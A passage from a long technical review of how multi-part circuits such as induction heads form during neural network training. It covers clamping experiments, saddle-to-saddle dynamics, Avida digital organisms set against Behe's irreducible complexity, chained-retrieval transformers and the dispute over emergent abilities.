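They describe this as even influence over the whole of training, but they calculated scores only for the period in which the heads formed, steps 1,000 to 1,999 in the smallest model. Even spacing would also be expected if the training text was in random order, as it usually is. The finding still makes a sudden supply of special data an unlikely trigger.

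The circuit did not depend on a few irreplaceable samples either. Induction scores still rose when the researchers blocked the gradients from 95 percent of samples in the period, and models with added or blocked samples eventually reached similar scores. Chen and colleagues conclude that the circuit builds up steadily until training passes a threshold. The retraining results support the claim that data contribute steadily, but they do not explain why there should be a threshold.

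In-context learning rose and fell with the strength of the induction heads in these experiments. This is further evidence that the two are linked, but repetitive text could also improve in-context learning through other components, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there may be hidden confounders. Their score measures only a sample's direct effect on the chosen head. Repetitive text might help an induction head partly by improving the previous-token head it depends on, and the method cannot separate this from the direct effect.

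If the supply of useful text is steady, the abrupt change must come mainly from the network, where how much it helps to improve one part depends on how well the others already work. Researchers can test this by fixing some parts in advance and training the rest.

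## Clamping parts of the circuit: why a plateau comes before the drop

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) fixed parts of the induction circuit from the first step of training and watched how a network learned the rest. They call this clamping. A clamped component does its job perfectly from the start, whereas ablation switches a component off. Because clamping changes the course of training, it can reveal what causes the network to learn as it does.

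### The task and the plateau

The network was a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, small enough to train in about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. Each training sequence began with two handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection, each followed by a label. It ended with a third character of the same class as one of the first two, and the network had to predict its label. If the sequence is A, 0, B, 1, A, the answer is 0.

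The researchers drew the labels at random from a set of five for every sequence, so A might have the label 0 in one sequence and 3 in the next. Memorising a label for each character is therefore useless. The network has to find the earlier A and copy the label that came after it, which is what an induction circuit does.

Early in training, the loss fell to about 0.69 and then plateaued, meaning that it barely fell any further. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of one half. The network had learned to pick from the two labels in the sequence but could not yet identify the right one, so its accuracy was 50 percent, compared with 20 percent from guessing among all five labels.

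The loss then dropped quickly to almost zero as heads in the second layer began to attend to the correct label, and accuracy reached 99.99 percent. The network also did well on 100 new classes of character and on pairs of labels that the researchers had held back from training, which showed that it had learned a general method rather than memorized sequences.

### Several heads for each job

All eight heads in the second layer came to behave at least a little like induction heads. The strongest, Head 3, reached 98 percent accuracy with the other seven switched off, and those seven together reached about 98 percent without it. Switching off any other single head made almost no difference.

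The first layer also had redundant heads. Three attended to the previous token, and each alone was enough to raise at least one strong induction head above chance. When Singh and colleagues switched off all three but kept intact the other route by which the first layer affects the answer, accuracy fell to 70 percent.

This network would fail Behe's test if each head counted as a part, because it keeps working without any one of them. It comes much closer to passing if the parts are jobs, since some head has to record the previous token and some head has to use that record. Ablating one head at a time doesn't reveal that both jobs are needed.

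The spare heads do help during training. Singh and colleagues trained the network again with only one working head in the second layer, repeating this for each of the eight heads. Every version learned the task almost perfectly, but later than the full network did. They also looked for evidence that the weaker heads specialise in correcting Head 3's mistakes, and found some for and some against.

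Barez and colleagues cite this study as a case where many heads develop gradually and together produce the sharp drop. That explanation is incomplete at best. The networks with a single second-layer head also had a plateau followed by a drop, so there must be a cause within the circuit that one head forms.

### Fixing one computation at a time

To find that cause, Singh and colleagues concentrated on Head 3 and divided the circuit's work into five computations:

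1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token into the residual stream at the current position.
3. The induction head reads its queries, keys and values from the right parts of the stream.
4. It matches the query to the right key.
5. It copies the label at that position to the output.

The researchers clamped activations, the numbers that pass between components when the network runs. For example, they clamped the matching by forcing Head 3 to put all its attention on the correct label. Freezing the relevant weights from a finished network was unreliable. A second layer learned much faster from a frozen first layer if both came from the same random starting weights than if they came from different ones, because each network stores its records in a different part of the residual stream.

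| What the researchers fixed | What the network had to learn | How the loss fell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Everything | A long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole first-layer job (1 and 2) | Matching and copying the label | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label | The first-layer job and matching | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
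| The first-layer job and matching | Copying the label | A smooth curve with no plateau |
| The first-layer job and copying the label | Matching | A nearly smooth curve |

They concluded that the circuit has three subcircuits: one records the previous token, one matches the query to a key, and one copies the label. The third computation is split between the last two, because matching uses the queries and keys while copying uses the values. The network learns matching and copying each more or less smoothly when the rest of the circuit already works. A plateau appears when it has to learn two or more subcircuits together.

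Earlier researchers mostly studied how the circuit finds the right position and assumed that copying was easy. The clamping experiments show that copying also contributes to the delay. The results were similar across five sets of random starting weights.

The same division explains why some data delay the circuit. The drop came later when the data had more classes of character or more labels. More classes made matching by itself take longer to learn without slowing copying, while more labels slowed only copying. Researchers looking only at the complete circuit would have seen a later drop in both cases and could not have told which part was responsible.

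Singh and colleagues corrected the attention in checkpoints from an ordinary training run and measured how well the network then copied. Copying improved abruptly across the checkpoints, but this result alone would have been misleading. In ordinary training, copying can improve only slowly while the matching is poor, so its progress has the same plateau as everything else. Only the clamped runs showed that copying causes no plateau of its own.

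This evidence has two gaps. Clamping the first layer also kept its records separate from the original tokens, which made the second layer's task easier than usual and may explain some of the speed-up. And the researchers never trained the first-layer subcircuit alone, so they did not show that it is learned smoothly.

The first layer's job of copying the previous token may be learned abruptly even by itself. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) analysed a single attention layer whose only task was to do this copying. With ordinary softmax attention, which rescales the scores so that the weights add up to one, the favoured solution jumped at about 300 training examples from attending equally everywhere to attending to the previous token. With linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the pattern sharpened gradually. Their theory concerns the amount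 of data, not the course of a training run, so it does not contradict the clamping results.

### Three numbers multiplied together

Singh and colleagues explain the plateau with a toy model in which three vectors have to multiply to give a target. The simplest version uses a single number for each subcircuit. Call them *a*, *b* and *c*, and suppose that the task is to make their product equal to 1:

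L = ½(1 − *abc*)²

Gradient descent with very small steps increases *a* at the speed *bc*(1 − *abc*), where 1 − *abc* is the remaining error. For a given error, each of the three numbers therefore grows in proportion to the product of the other two.

If all three start equal, they stay equal, and each grows at speed *x*²(1 − *x*³), where *x* is their shared value. At *x* = 0.01, the speed is only about 0.0001. One unit of time is 1/η training steps, where η is the learning rate.

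| Time | *x* | Product | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.500 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.000008 | 0.500 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 98.1 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.383 |
| 99.5 | 0.90 | 0.729 | 0.037 |

The climb takes about 100 time units. Over the first 90, each number grows tenfold, but the loss falls by only 0.2 percent. Almost all the improvement comes in the last few units, even though the numbers follow the same equation throughout.

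Clamping *c* at 1 leaves two numbers to learn, and each grows at the speed *x*(1 − *x*²). While *x* is small, this growth is exponential, and getting from 0.01 to near 1 takes about ln(100) ≈ 4.6 time units. If *b* is also clamped, the remaining number grows at the speed 1 − *x*, which is highest at the start, so there is no plateau.

| Numbers left to learn | Speed of each | Speed at 0.01 | Time until the product is one half |
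| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three | *x*²(1 − *x*³) | 0.0001 | 99 |
| Two | *x*(1 − *x*²) | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| One | 1 − *x* | 0.99 | 0.7 |

The starting value matters much more with three numbers than with two. If the numbers start at 0.001 instead of 0.01, three take ten times as long, about 1,000 units, while two take only 2.3 units longer.

*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) proves that the same pattern holds for a class of real networks with many weights in each layer. Suppose *r* layers start with small weights of size ε and the rest start at normal size. The time before the network begins to learn is roughly constant for *r* = 1, proportional to log(1/ε) for *r* = 2, and proportional to 1/ε^(*r*−2) for larger *r*. Only the layers that start small affect this scaling, however deep the network is. The theorem covers the first plateau in networks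 without attention and assumes the inputs have some simple correlation with the target.

The signal to each of *a*, *b* and *c* is the product of the other two, so if two or more of them start at exactly zero, none of them ever changes. If only one starts at zero, the other two still give it a signal and it grows.

The point where all three numbers are zero is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some changes to the weights still lower the loss. Raising all three numbers to 0.01 lowers the loss by only about one millionth. Raising two to 0.01 and lowering the third to -0.01 increases it by the same amount. Singh and colleagues prove that their version with vectors also has a saddle point there. A network that starts close to such a point has a very small gradient, which accounts for the plateau.

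This helps explain how training can produce parts that are useless alone. A new network starts with random weights, so its parts are rarely completely absent. An untrained attention head, for example, spreads its attention over all positions, including the right one. Because each part is slightly present, it gets a small training signal, which grows stronger as the other parts improve. The loss in the toy model never has to rise along the way, so training crosses a plateau rather than a fitness valley.

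Singh and colleagues also tested what happens when a part works only partially. They fixed Head 3's attention at various mixtures of the correct and the incorrect label, such as 70 percent and 30 percent, and let the network learn the rest. The weaker the preference for the correct label, the slower the network learned, and with no preference the usual plateau returned. The toy model behaves similarly. Holding *c* at 0.1 instead of 1 gives a time of about 58 units, which is far longer than 4.6 but still much shorter than 99.

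When they forced the head to attend only to the wrong label, the network unexpectedly also learned quickly, by copying both labels and then subtracting the wrong one. So a different circuit can do the same job, though it did not appear in ordinary training with five labels.

The toy model's exact times do not carry over to this network. Singh and colleagues trained with Adam, a common refinement of gradient descent that enlarges the steps for weights whose gradients are consistently small. This should shorten the plateau. The toy model also has only one way of getting the answer right. But it does explain why the plateau shortens with each part the researchers supply.

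### From one saddle point to the next

Some training runs have several plateaus, each followed by a drop. The product model explains why a single plateau is long, but not how many there will be. Researchers have developed a theory of saddle-to-saddle dynamics to explain the number, in which training passes close to one saddle point after another.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) explains in general where these saddle points come from. Suppose a network with one attention head has reached the lowest loss it can achieve. A network with two heads can copy this solution exactly, for instance by leaving its second head at zero. The gradient there is still zero, so plain gradient descent would stop. But the point is a saddle, because a small change to the second head's weights could usually lower the loss.

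A large network contains the best solutions of smaller networks as saddle points, and training can stay near them for a long time. Two heads with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they remain identical and act as a single head. If the weights start close to such an arrangement, the network behaves for a while as though it had fewer heads.

On this theory, a plateau is a period when the network uses a solution that a smaller network could express. The drop comes when one or a few more units (neurons or attention heads, depending on the architecture) start to contribute. The network then approaches the best solution for the larger number of units, and the next plateau begins.

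Units join one at a time only if some of them grow much faster than others. In attention layers, small differences in the starting weights can cause this. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a number *v* that grows at the rate *v*². If one head starts at 0.02 and another at 0.01, the first reaches 1 after 49 time units. By then the second has only reached about 0.02, so the twofold difference between them has grown to about fiftyfold.

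In linear networks, whose output is a product of weight matrices applied to the input, the differences come from the data. Suppose a network has to learn two features, each as a product of two numbers that start at 0.01, and the targets for the products are 1 and ½. The first product is halfway to its target after 4.6 time units and the second after 8.5, so the loss falls in two steps. If both targets were 1, it would fall in one step.

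Because the causes differ, the theory predicts that the same change to a network can have different effects:

| Change | Linear network | Linear attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More units | Little effect | Shorter plateaus |
| Features of equal strength | Only the first plateau remains | Plateaus become shorter but do not disappear |

More heads help because the gaps between their random starting values are narrower, so the next head starts less far behind. Zhang and colleagues confirmed these predictions in simulations, along with the finding that larger random starting weights make plateaus shorter and less distinct, since training no longer passes so close to the saddle points. When they started a linear network with large weights that made it behave like a network with only a few units, the loss fell immediately and the plateaus came later.

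The way engineers write the attention calculation can affect learning as much as the data does. Theorists often merge the query and key matrices into one. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that in-context learning arrives abruptly when the matrices are merged, but improves in stages when they are separate, as they are in practical models.

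Singh and colleagues found that eight heads learned faster than one. This agrees with the prediction about attention but does not test it directly, because their network had two layers of softmax attention and the prediction concerns a single layer of linear attention. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) comes closer to practical models. It describes softmax heads that first compete for the same dominant pattern and then specialise one after another. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) adds a reason why attention often develops late. If all the weights start near zero, the attention weights have almost no gradient at first, so the weights around them grow first.

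The theory is still far from covering a full language model. Zhang and colleagues analyse how weights grow in networks with two layers of weights, but offer only a conjecture for deeper ones. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), nobody has proved that deeper networks follow this pattern for the whole of training. Barez and colleagues say that the link between saddle-to-saddle dynamics and the specialisation of heads is not fully established in realistic transformers. The theory probably does not fit even some simple networks, including those whose neurons use the common tanh function.

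### Does the circuit need help from other mechanisms?

In the toy model, three parts grow together without help from anything else. A real network can form many other mechanisms during the plateau, and one of them might be a stepping-stone circuit, a circuit that makes a later one easier to learn. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) tested this in a network simple enough for them to list everything it could learn.

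Their task resembles the one with handwritten characters. The network receives *N* pairs of items and labels, followed by one of the items, and has to give that item's label. The items and labels are random vectors. The network has two attention layers with one head each and a final output layer. In their main experiment, it had about 28,000 weights.

Muşat and colleagues proved that training uses very little of this freedom. If all the weights start at zero and the data have no preferred direction, the weights can only ever change in 19 independent ways, however large the network is. They call the amounts of these changes pseudo-parameters. By the end of training, just three of the 19 were large, and they correspond to the parts of an induction circuit:

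- α makes each label attend to the item just before it.
- β makes the final item attend to the label that has recorded a matching item.
- γ sends the label found in this way to the output.

The researchers then retrained the network, allowing only these three pseudo-parameters to change. The induction circuit formed just as well and slightly sooner, so changes in the other 16 had not been helping. In this task, the circuit can form without anything outside it developing first.

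This network learned even though it started at exactly zero, where the toy model would be stuck forever. The softmax explains the difference. When all the attention scores are zero, the attention weights are equal, so an untrained head returns the average of everything it can attend to, including a little of the correct label. It is as if two of the three numbers in the toy model started slightly above zero, even though the network's parameters did not.

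The three parts emerge in a fixed order, beginning at the output. At the start only γ has a gradient, which is 1/*N*. γ grows until the network outputs the average of the items and labels, which is slightly better than outputting nothing. Once γ is close to 1, β begins to grow at about 1/(2*N*²), because each label already contains a weak trace of the item before it. With 16 pairs, this is 32 times slower than the initial growth of γ. The gradient for α is proportional to β, so α grows last.

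The total time is therefore proportional to *N*² when *N* is large, so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples it. Lavie and colleagues point out that a result of this kind gives the time at which the parts emerge, but cannot show whether the change is truly discontinuous or continuous and fast.

This order agrees with *Birth of a Transformer*, where the copying matrix was also learned before the matching could be. But it differs from the order in the Pythia language models, where previous-token heads formed before induction heads. This is probably because a record of the previous token helps predict common phrases in natural text. In Muşat and colleagues' task, the record is useful only in the induction circuit, so improving it does little to reduce the loss until the other parts are in place.

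Their experiment made the circuit easier to learn by storing each layer's output separately instead of adding it to a shared residual stream. The second layer therefore never had to separate the first layer's record from the original token, which is part of the third computation in Singh and colleagues' list. The researchers also trained a more standard transformer with a shared stream and found the same three-part structure in its final weights, but they did not repeat the test with the other changes blocked. A stepping stone might still help a network with a shared stream learn where to read.

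The average that the network outputs early in training is also an intermediate stage, and it lowers the loss. But the part that produces it, γ, belongs to the final circuit. γ outputs an average before the attention layers have learned where to attend.

The induction circuit is also short. In the toy model, three numbers that start at 0.01 take about 100 time units to learn, four take about 5,000, and five take more than 300,000. A function with that many parts might never appear in a training run of ordinary length unless something builds some of the parts first, so the order in which a network can learn them matters. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) describes theoretical results for tasks where the features form a staircase, each one easier to learn once the network has learned the one before. In these tasks, the largest jump between steps determines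 the total learning time.

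## Digital organisms and chained retrieval: functions that needed simpler ones rewarded

Two experiments, one with evolving computer programs and one with transformers, tested whether a complex function can form when the simpler functions it could build on are not rewarded. In each, some runs rewarded simpler functions and others rewarded only the complex one.

### Programs that copy themselves

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes an experiment on digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves. The copies contain random errors, and the programs compete for processing time and space, so they evolve by natural selection. They run in software called Avida.

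An organism's genome is a sequence of instructions from a set of 26. Each population started with 3,600 copies of the same 50-instruction program. Fifteen instructions made the program copy itself, and the other 35 did nothing. During copying, each instruction had a 1 in 400 chance of changing into another, and errors could also add or delete instructions.

An organism could earn extra processing time by reading two strings of 32 ones and zeros and outputting the correct result of a logic function. The hardest function was EQU ("equals"), which gives 1 wherever the two strings agree and 0 wherever they differ. Only one of the 26 instructions, nand, performs logic. It gives 0 wherever both inputs are 1, and otherwise gives 1.

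EQU takes at least five nand operations. The shortest program the researchers could write for it has 19 instructions, because the program also has to move results around. The table shows the logic of EQU on two four-digit strings, X = 1100 and Y = 1010.

| Operation | Result | Name of the function | Reward (speed multiplied by) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X nand Y | 0111 | NAND | 2 |
| Y nand 0111 | 1101 | OR_N (X or not Y) | 4 |
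| X nand 0111 | 1011 | OR_N (Y or not X) | 4 |
| 1101 nand 1011 | 0110 | XOR | 16 |
| 0110 nand 0110 | 1001 | EQU | 32 |

Every intermediate result here was itself a function the researchers rewarded. They rewarded nine functions in all, each once per lifetime, and the reward multiplier doubled with each extra nand a function required. Even the easiest function was more than one mutation away from the starting program.

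| What the researchers rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
| --- | --- |
| All nine functions | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
| Only EQU | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU had more chances to find it. They tried an average of 21.5 million genomes each, compared with 12.2 million for populations rewarded for all nine functions, because their genomes stayed smaller and their generations were shorter.

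The middle row covers 36 different sets of rewards, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once under every set, so no single simpler function or pair of them was essential. The success rate fell from 46 to 34 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

### One lineage, step by step

Avida can record every ancestor of an organism. The study's *Supplementary Information* (2003) lists each mutation in one lineage up to the first organism that performed EQU. The lineage had 111 steps, each a generation in which the offspring differed from its parent. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it.

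NAND appeared at step 17 and doubled the organism's fitness. At step 20, a mutation destroyed NAND but produced OR_N, which was worth twice as much as NAND, and NAND returned two steps later. After more such exchanges, the lineage could perform seven of the eight simpler functions by step 100. It still lacked XOR, even though the researchers' own program computes XOR on the way to EQU.

Most of the harmful mutations reduced fitness by less than 3 percent, but two reduced it by more than half. One, at step 63, slowed copying, and the next mutation repaired the damage. The other, at step 110, destroyed NAND, and only two organisms had the resulting genome. One of them had a descendant with a second mutation, two positions away, that produced EQU. The second mutation also destroyed AND, but it still multiplied fitness by eight, so the two mutations together raised fitness about fourfold.

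When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first organism with EQU, EQU disappeared. EQU therefore depended on the mutation, which had not just happened to be present when EQU arose, and the lineage had crossed a fitness valley. In 3 of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a mutation that had been harmful one step earlier.

Such crossings are probably much rarer in living things, because Avida's mutation rate per instruction is far higher than the rate per gene in most organisms. Barton and Zuidema (2003) estimate that if a harmful mutation arises at rate *μ*₁ and lowers fitness by a fraction *s*, it lasts for about 1/*s* generations. If the mutation that rescues it arises at rate *μ*₂, successful pairs occur at a rate of about *μ*₁*μ*₂/*s*. Cutting all mutation rates by a factor of a thousand therefore makes pairs a million times rarer, while single mutations become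 only a thousand times rarer.

The first organism that could perform EQU had 60 instructions. Lenski and colleagues replaced each with a blank in turn and found that 35 of them were each necessary for EQU. EQU therefore passes Behe's 1996 test with 35 parts, although a single mutation had completed it. Mutation had produced 27 of the 35, and 26 of those were in place before EQU appeared. Simpler functions in the same organism also used 22 of the 35, so EQU arose largely by co-option.

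Counting parts in this way can miss some. In another population, EQU seemed to need only 17 instructions, fewer than in the shortest program the researchers could write. The genome contained backups that hid the importance of some instructions, as spare attention heads did in Singh and colleagues' network.

By Behe's second definition, the pathway has a degree of irreducible complexity of at least one, because EQU required the mutation at step 110, which was selected against.

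### Following a chain of links

Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, made a similar comparison in neural networks. The task was to follow a chain of links. Given "a = 3, b = a, c = b" and asked for c, a network has to go from c to b, b to a, and a to 3. That chain has three links, so *D* = 3. An induction circuit performs the one-link version of this task.

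In the experiments, each sequence contained four chains of random vectors with their links mixed together. One set of networks had to output only the last item of each chain, and another had to output every item along the way. Muşat trained 64 networks of each kind, eight for each depth from one to eight layers.

All 64 networks trained on only the final answer failed, even though their chains had just three links. Their error stayed above 0.7, and averaging the four possible answers would give an error of about 0.75. Networks trained on every item had five-link chains and learned the links in order, nearest first, in every run. More distant links required more layers.

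To see how the circuit formed, Muşat trained a 24-layer network with one head per layer on chains of four links, again scoring every item. Training lasted 800 epochs, or passes through the data.

| Layers of the new heads | What the heads added | When they appeared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 and 21 | An induction circuit that follows the first link | Abruptly, after 450 epochs of slow learning |
| 22 | The second link, using the induction circuit | Soon afterwards |
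| 23 | The third link, using the heads in layers 14, 21 and 22 | Next |
| 24 | The fourth link, using the same earlier heads | Much later than the head in layer 23 |

Muşat suggests that the head in layer 24 took longer because reusing the existing circuit required larger changes to it. When Muşat replaced the attention patterns with idealised versions of this circuit, the error rose only from 0.031 to 0.045, so the description accounts for most of what the network does.

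Three 12-layer networks trained on chains of three links formed different circuits. Each circuit began with a head that joined the two items of a pair, as a previous-token head does, but the circuits had little else in common. All three used four heads, although three would have been enough.

Disabling one useful attention path at a time usually raised the error from below 0.05 to between 0.17 and 0.89, but disabling the head that joined the pairs raised it to no more than 0.1. Muşat disabled that head by making it attend equally everywhere, which may have let a little of the right information through.

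Comparing the two training targets gives causal evidence that intermediate answers matter, at least within the 10,000 training steps Muşat allowed. The evidence for the order in which heads reused each other is observational and comes from a single network. The intermediate answers also gave the network more information about each sequence, so the experiment alone cannot show whether the network trained without them lacked information or usable steps.

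### Why a final answer gives so little help

*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025), a mathematical study of a related task, suggests that the steps matter. The task combines links given in the prompt with links that a network has to memorise. For example, a prompt might state that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, then ask when John plays. The network has to supply the link between quarterbacks and football from its weights. The task in the study alternates *k* links of each kind, and each link is a reordering of the same *N* items.

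A transformer can perform this task with log₂*k* + 1 layers, or five layers for *k* = 16. The first layer follows single links, and each later layer joins two stretches of equal length, so the distance covered doubles each time, from 1 link to 2, 4, 8 and 16.

Such a network is much harder to learn than to write down. Wang and colleagues prove that if the data contain only full-length chains, the number of examples or the amount of computation must grow exponentially with *k*. The proof covers any method that learns only from averages over the data, a standard way to model gradient descent. Yet a number of examples roughly proportional to *Nk* contains enough information to identify the hidden links.

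The task is hard to learn because learning only some of the hidden links does not improve the answer. A network that has learned all but one still ends up at an effectively random item, so it gets no credit for the links it has learned. This is the puzzle of useless parts again, but here researchers can prove how much it hinders learning.

If the data also include chains of length 1, 2, 4 and so on, the number of examples required grows only polynomially in *k* and *N*. Training can go through the lengths in order or mix them from the start. Even in a mixture, the layers learn in sequence, because a layer gets almost no gradient until the layer before it works. On average, the mixture is equivalent to asking for several intermediate answers about each chain, which is close to what Muşat did.

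The proofs use a simplified network in which the matrices that copy information are set to suitable values in advance and each layer is trained with one large step. They also assume that *k* is a power of two. But Wang and colleagues also trained a standard transformer, which learned the task for chains of length 4 when trained on a mixture of lengths 1, 2 and 4, but failed when trained only on length 4.

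### Did the experimenters supply the steps?

Winston Ewert, William Dembski and Robert Marks argued in a 2009 conference paper that the Avida researchers had themselves supplied the steps to the complex function by rewarding simpler ones. They call these rewards "stair step active information", meaning knowledge about the target that the programmers put in. Their main evidence is that none of the 50 populations evolved the target function without those rewards. A page on Marks's website, *Winston Ewert, William Dembski, and Robert Marks Publish Mainstream Scientific Paper*, summarises the paper.

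Lenski and colleagues had anticipated the objection and replied that evolutionary theory requires useful simpler functions, which their own control confirmed. The Panda's Thumb's *Once again, desperately dissing Avida* (2014) adds that the 23 successful populations evolved 23 different programs for EQU, none of which matched the researchers' own. The rewards depended only on an organism's output, not on how it produced that output.

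The critics are right that the result depends on Avida's generous rewards, which rise steadily with a function's difficulty. Nothing guarantees this pattern in nature. But the experiment shows that if simpler functions are useful, mutation and selection can build a function with dozens of interdependent parts.

Ewert later argued that a single instruction is too simple to count as a part in Behe's sense, because there are only 26 kinds. The Panda's Thumb replies that Behe's definition has no such requirement, and that the same rule would disqualify any protein, since proteins consist of 20 kinds of amino acid. This answers the point about definitions, but each part of a flagellum is still a whole protein, which is much harder to produce than one instruction.

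The objection applies more strongly to Muşat's experiment, where the rewarded answers were the actual steps of the solution.

| | Avida | Chained retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success when only the complex function counted | 0 of 50 populations | 0 of 64 networks |
| Simpler functions involved | At least four in every successful population, but no particular one | Every earlier link, in a fixed order |
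| What happened to them | The mutation that produced EQU destroyed at least one in 20 of 23 populations | Later heads went on using the earlier ones |

In Avida, selection could favor an organism that gained EQU but lost a simpler function, because EQU earned a larger reward, whereas in chained retrieval the network still needed the first link, because the second starts where the first ends. Neither experiment removed the rewards for simpler functions after the complex one had formed, so neither shows whether the complex function could have survived without those rewards.

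### Partial answers that pay for themselves

Sometimes a network gets credit for partial solutions even though the experimenters score only the final answer. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer to infer which of three tasks applied. Each task gave a different set of labels to the same 64 classes of item. Each sequence showed four items with their labels under one task, followed by a new item to label. The correct label might not appear in the sequence, so copying was not enough.

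Accuracy rose in three phases, with a different circuit in each.

| Accuracy | What the network used |
| --- | --- |
| 30 to 40 percent | The new item alone |
| About 75 percent | The new item and the four labels, ignoring which item each label belonged to |
| 100 percent | The four complete pairs of item and label |

In the first phase, the network had memorised the item's three labels, one for each task, and was choosing among them. The second circuit works by elimination. Suppose there are two tasks, and an item's label is 7 under one and 4 under the other. If each label belongs to only one class and 4 is already attached to another item in the sequence, the answer must be 7. With *K* classes, this method should be right with probability ½ + 2/(*K* − 1), or 79 percent for 8 classes and 56 percent for 32. Networks restricted to this circuit closely matched the prediction.

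The final circuit was a rearrangement of the second circuit. Attention to the labels moved from the first layer to the second, while the first layer began to join each label to its item. In Muşat's network, by contrast, new heads used the existing circuit without replacing it. GPT-2 XL, an already trained language model, has an arrangement similar to the final circuit, with joining strongest in its early layers and attention to labels strongest in its later ones. Minegishi and colleagues could not observe how that arrangement had formed.

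The network could reach the final circuit without going through every intermediate phase. It skipped the first phase with 32 classes and the second with 128 or more. The experiment did not test whether the earlier circuits made the final one easier to learn. It shows that separate rewards are unnecessary when a partial solution gives better answers, though the researchers had chosen a task with that property.

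### What nature and ordinary text provide

In living things, the environment determines which simpler functions are useful. The ancestral hormone receptor and the enzymes that digest pentachlorophenol suggest that the environment sometimes provides the necessary steps, but these examples don't show how often. Barton and Zuidema point out that population genetics can predict how a population will change once the fitness of each variant is known, but not which variants are possible. They add that a genome can change in so many directions that an uphill route is more likely than a simple drawing of hills and valleys suggests.

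There is some evidence that language models get enough simpler tasks in their training. Muşat gave existing models invented chains, such as a series of equations, and told them to answer without writing out the steps. The models were almost perfect on chains of up to five links, with no special training for the task. Because the chains were invented, the models could not have memorised the answers. Muşat suggests that natural text helps because it contains tasks at many levels of difficulty.

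Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for such a progression in ordinary training. They tested saved copies of nine models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 53 simple tasks and 38 combinations of them. One combination, turning "write" into "WRITING", requires both the "-ing" form and capital letters. Copying was the first skill to appear, and combined tasks mostly appeared after their components. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 means an identical order.

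We would expect this order if simple skills help to build complex ones. But the combination would usually come later even if learning the components separately gave no help, because a model can hardly write "WRITING" reliably if it often gets the "-ing" form or the capitals wrong. The similarity between models held when Liu and colleagues defined success as a fixed level of accuracy, but not when they measured it relative to each model's best score.

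Training text may provide fewer intermediate steps toward combining facts from memory. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) cites an experiment in which models learned to combine *k* facts without writing out the steps, but the data they needed grew exponentially with *k*. It also notes that earlier tests did not control which facts had appeared together in the training text, so a model that seems to combine two facts may have seen them side by side.

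### Are sudden abilities an artefact of measurement?

Researchers also dispute whether abrupt gains are real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that such jumps can come from the way researchers score a model's answers.

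Suppose, for example, that a model has to produce a five-digit sum, gets each digit right with probability *p*, and earns credit only if all five are right. Its score is *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3 to 17 to 59 percent. Accuracy on each digit improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then climbs. Quanta Magazine reports that when the researchers used measures that gave credit for partly correct sums, performance improved gradually and predictably as models got larger.

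Muşat replies that small models do lack some abilities. Under simplified assumptions about how attention carries information, a network needs at least log₃(2*D*) layers to follow a chain of *D* links, because each layer can at most triple the stretch of the chain that a position has information about. A network with fewer layers fails no matter how researchers score it.

The reply, like the original dispute, concerns model size, not sudden changes during training. It also explains only a limited amount about large models, because a chain of five links needs at least three layers and a chain of forty at least four, and nearly every modern language model has more layers than chains of ordinary length require. And if each extra layer lets a network follow a few more links, a score that credits every link could still rise gradually with size.

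The dispute remains open. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, concludes that smoother measures remove some jumps but not all. For example, models trained from different random starting points sometimes fall into two separate groups instead of spreading out evenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the abrupt changes in the induction circuit or in Muşat's 24-layer network, because both appeared in the loss, which reflects small improvements. But such scoring could affect the results of Liu and colleagues, who counted only exact answers.

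A gradual accuracy curve can also hide changes in a network's circuits. When Minegishi and colleagues gave their network two heads per layer, accuracy rose without clear phases. One head had settled on the circuit that ignores the examples while the other moved towards the one that uses them fully. Around step 30,000, the second head's attention briefly matched the circuit that works by elimination, but this change did not show in the accuracy curve.

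## Two strategies that share a layer

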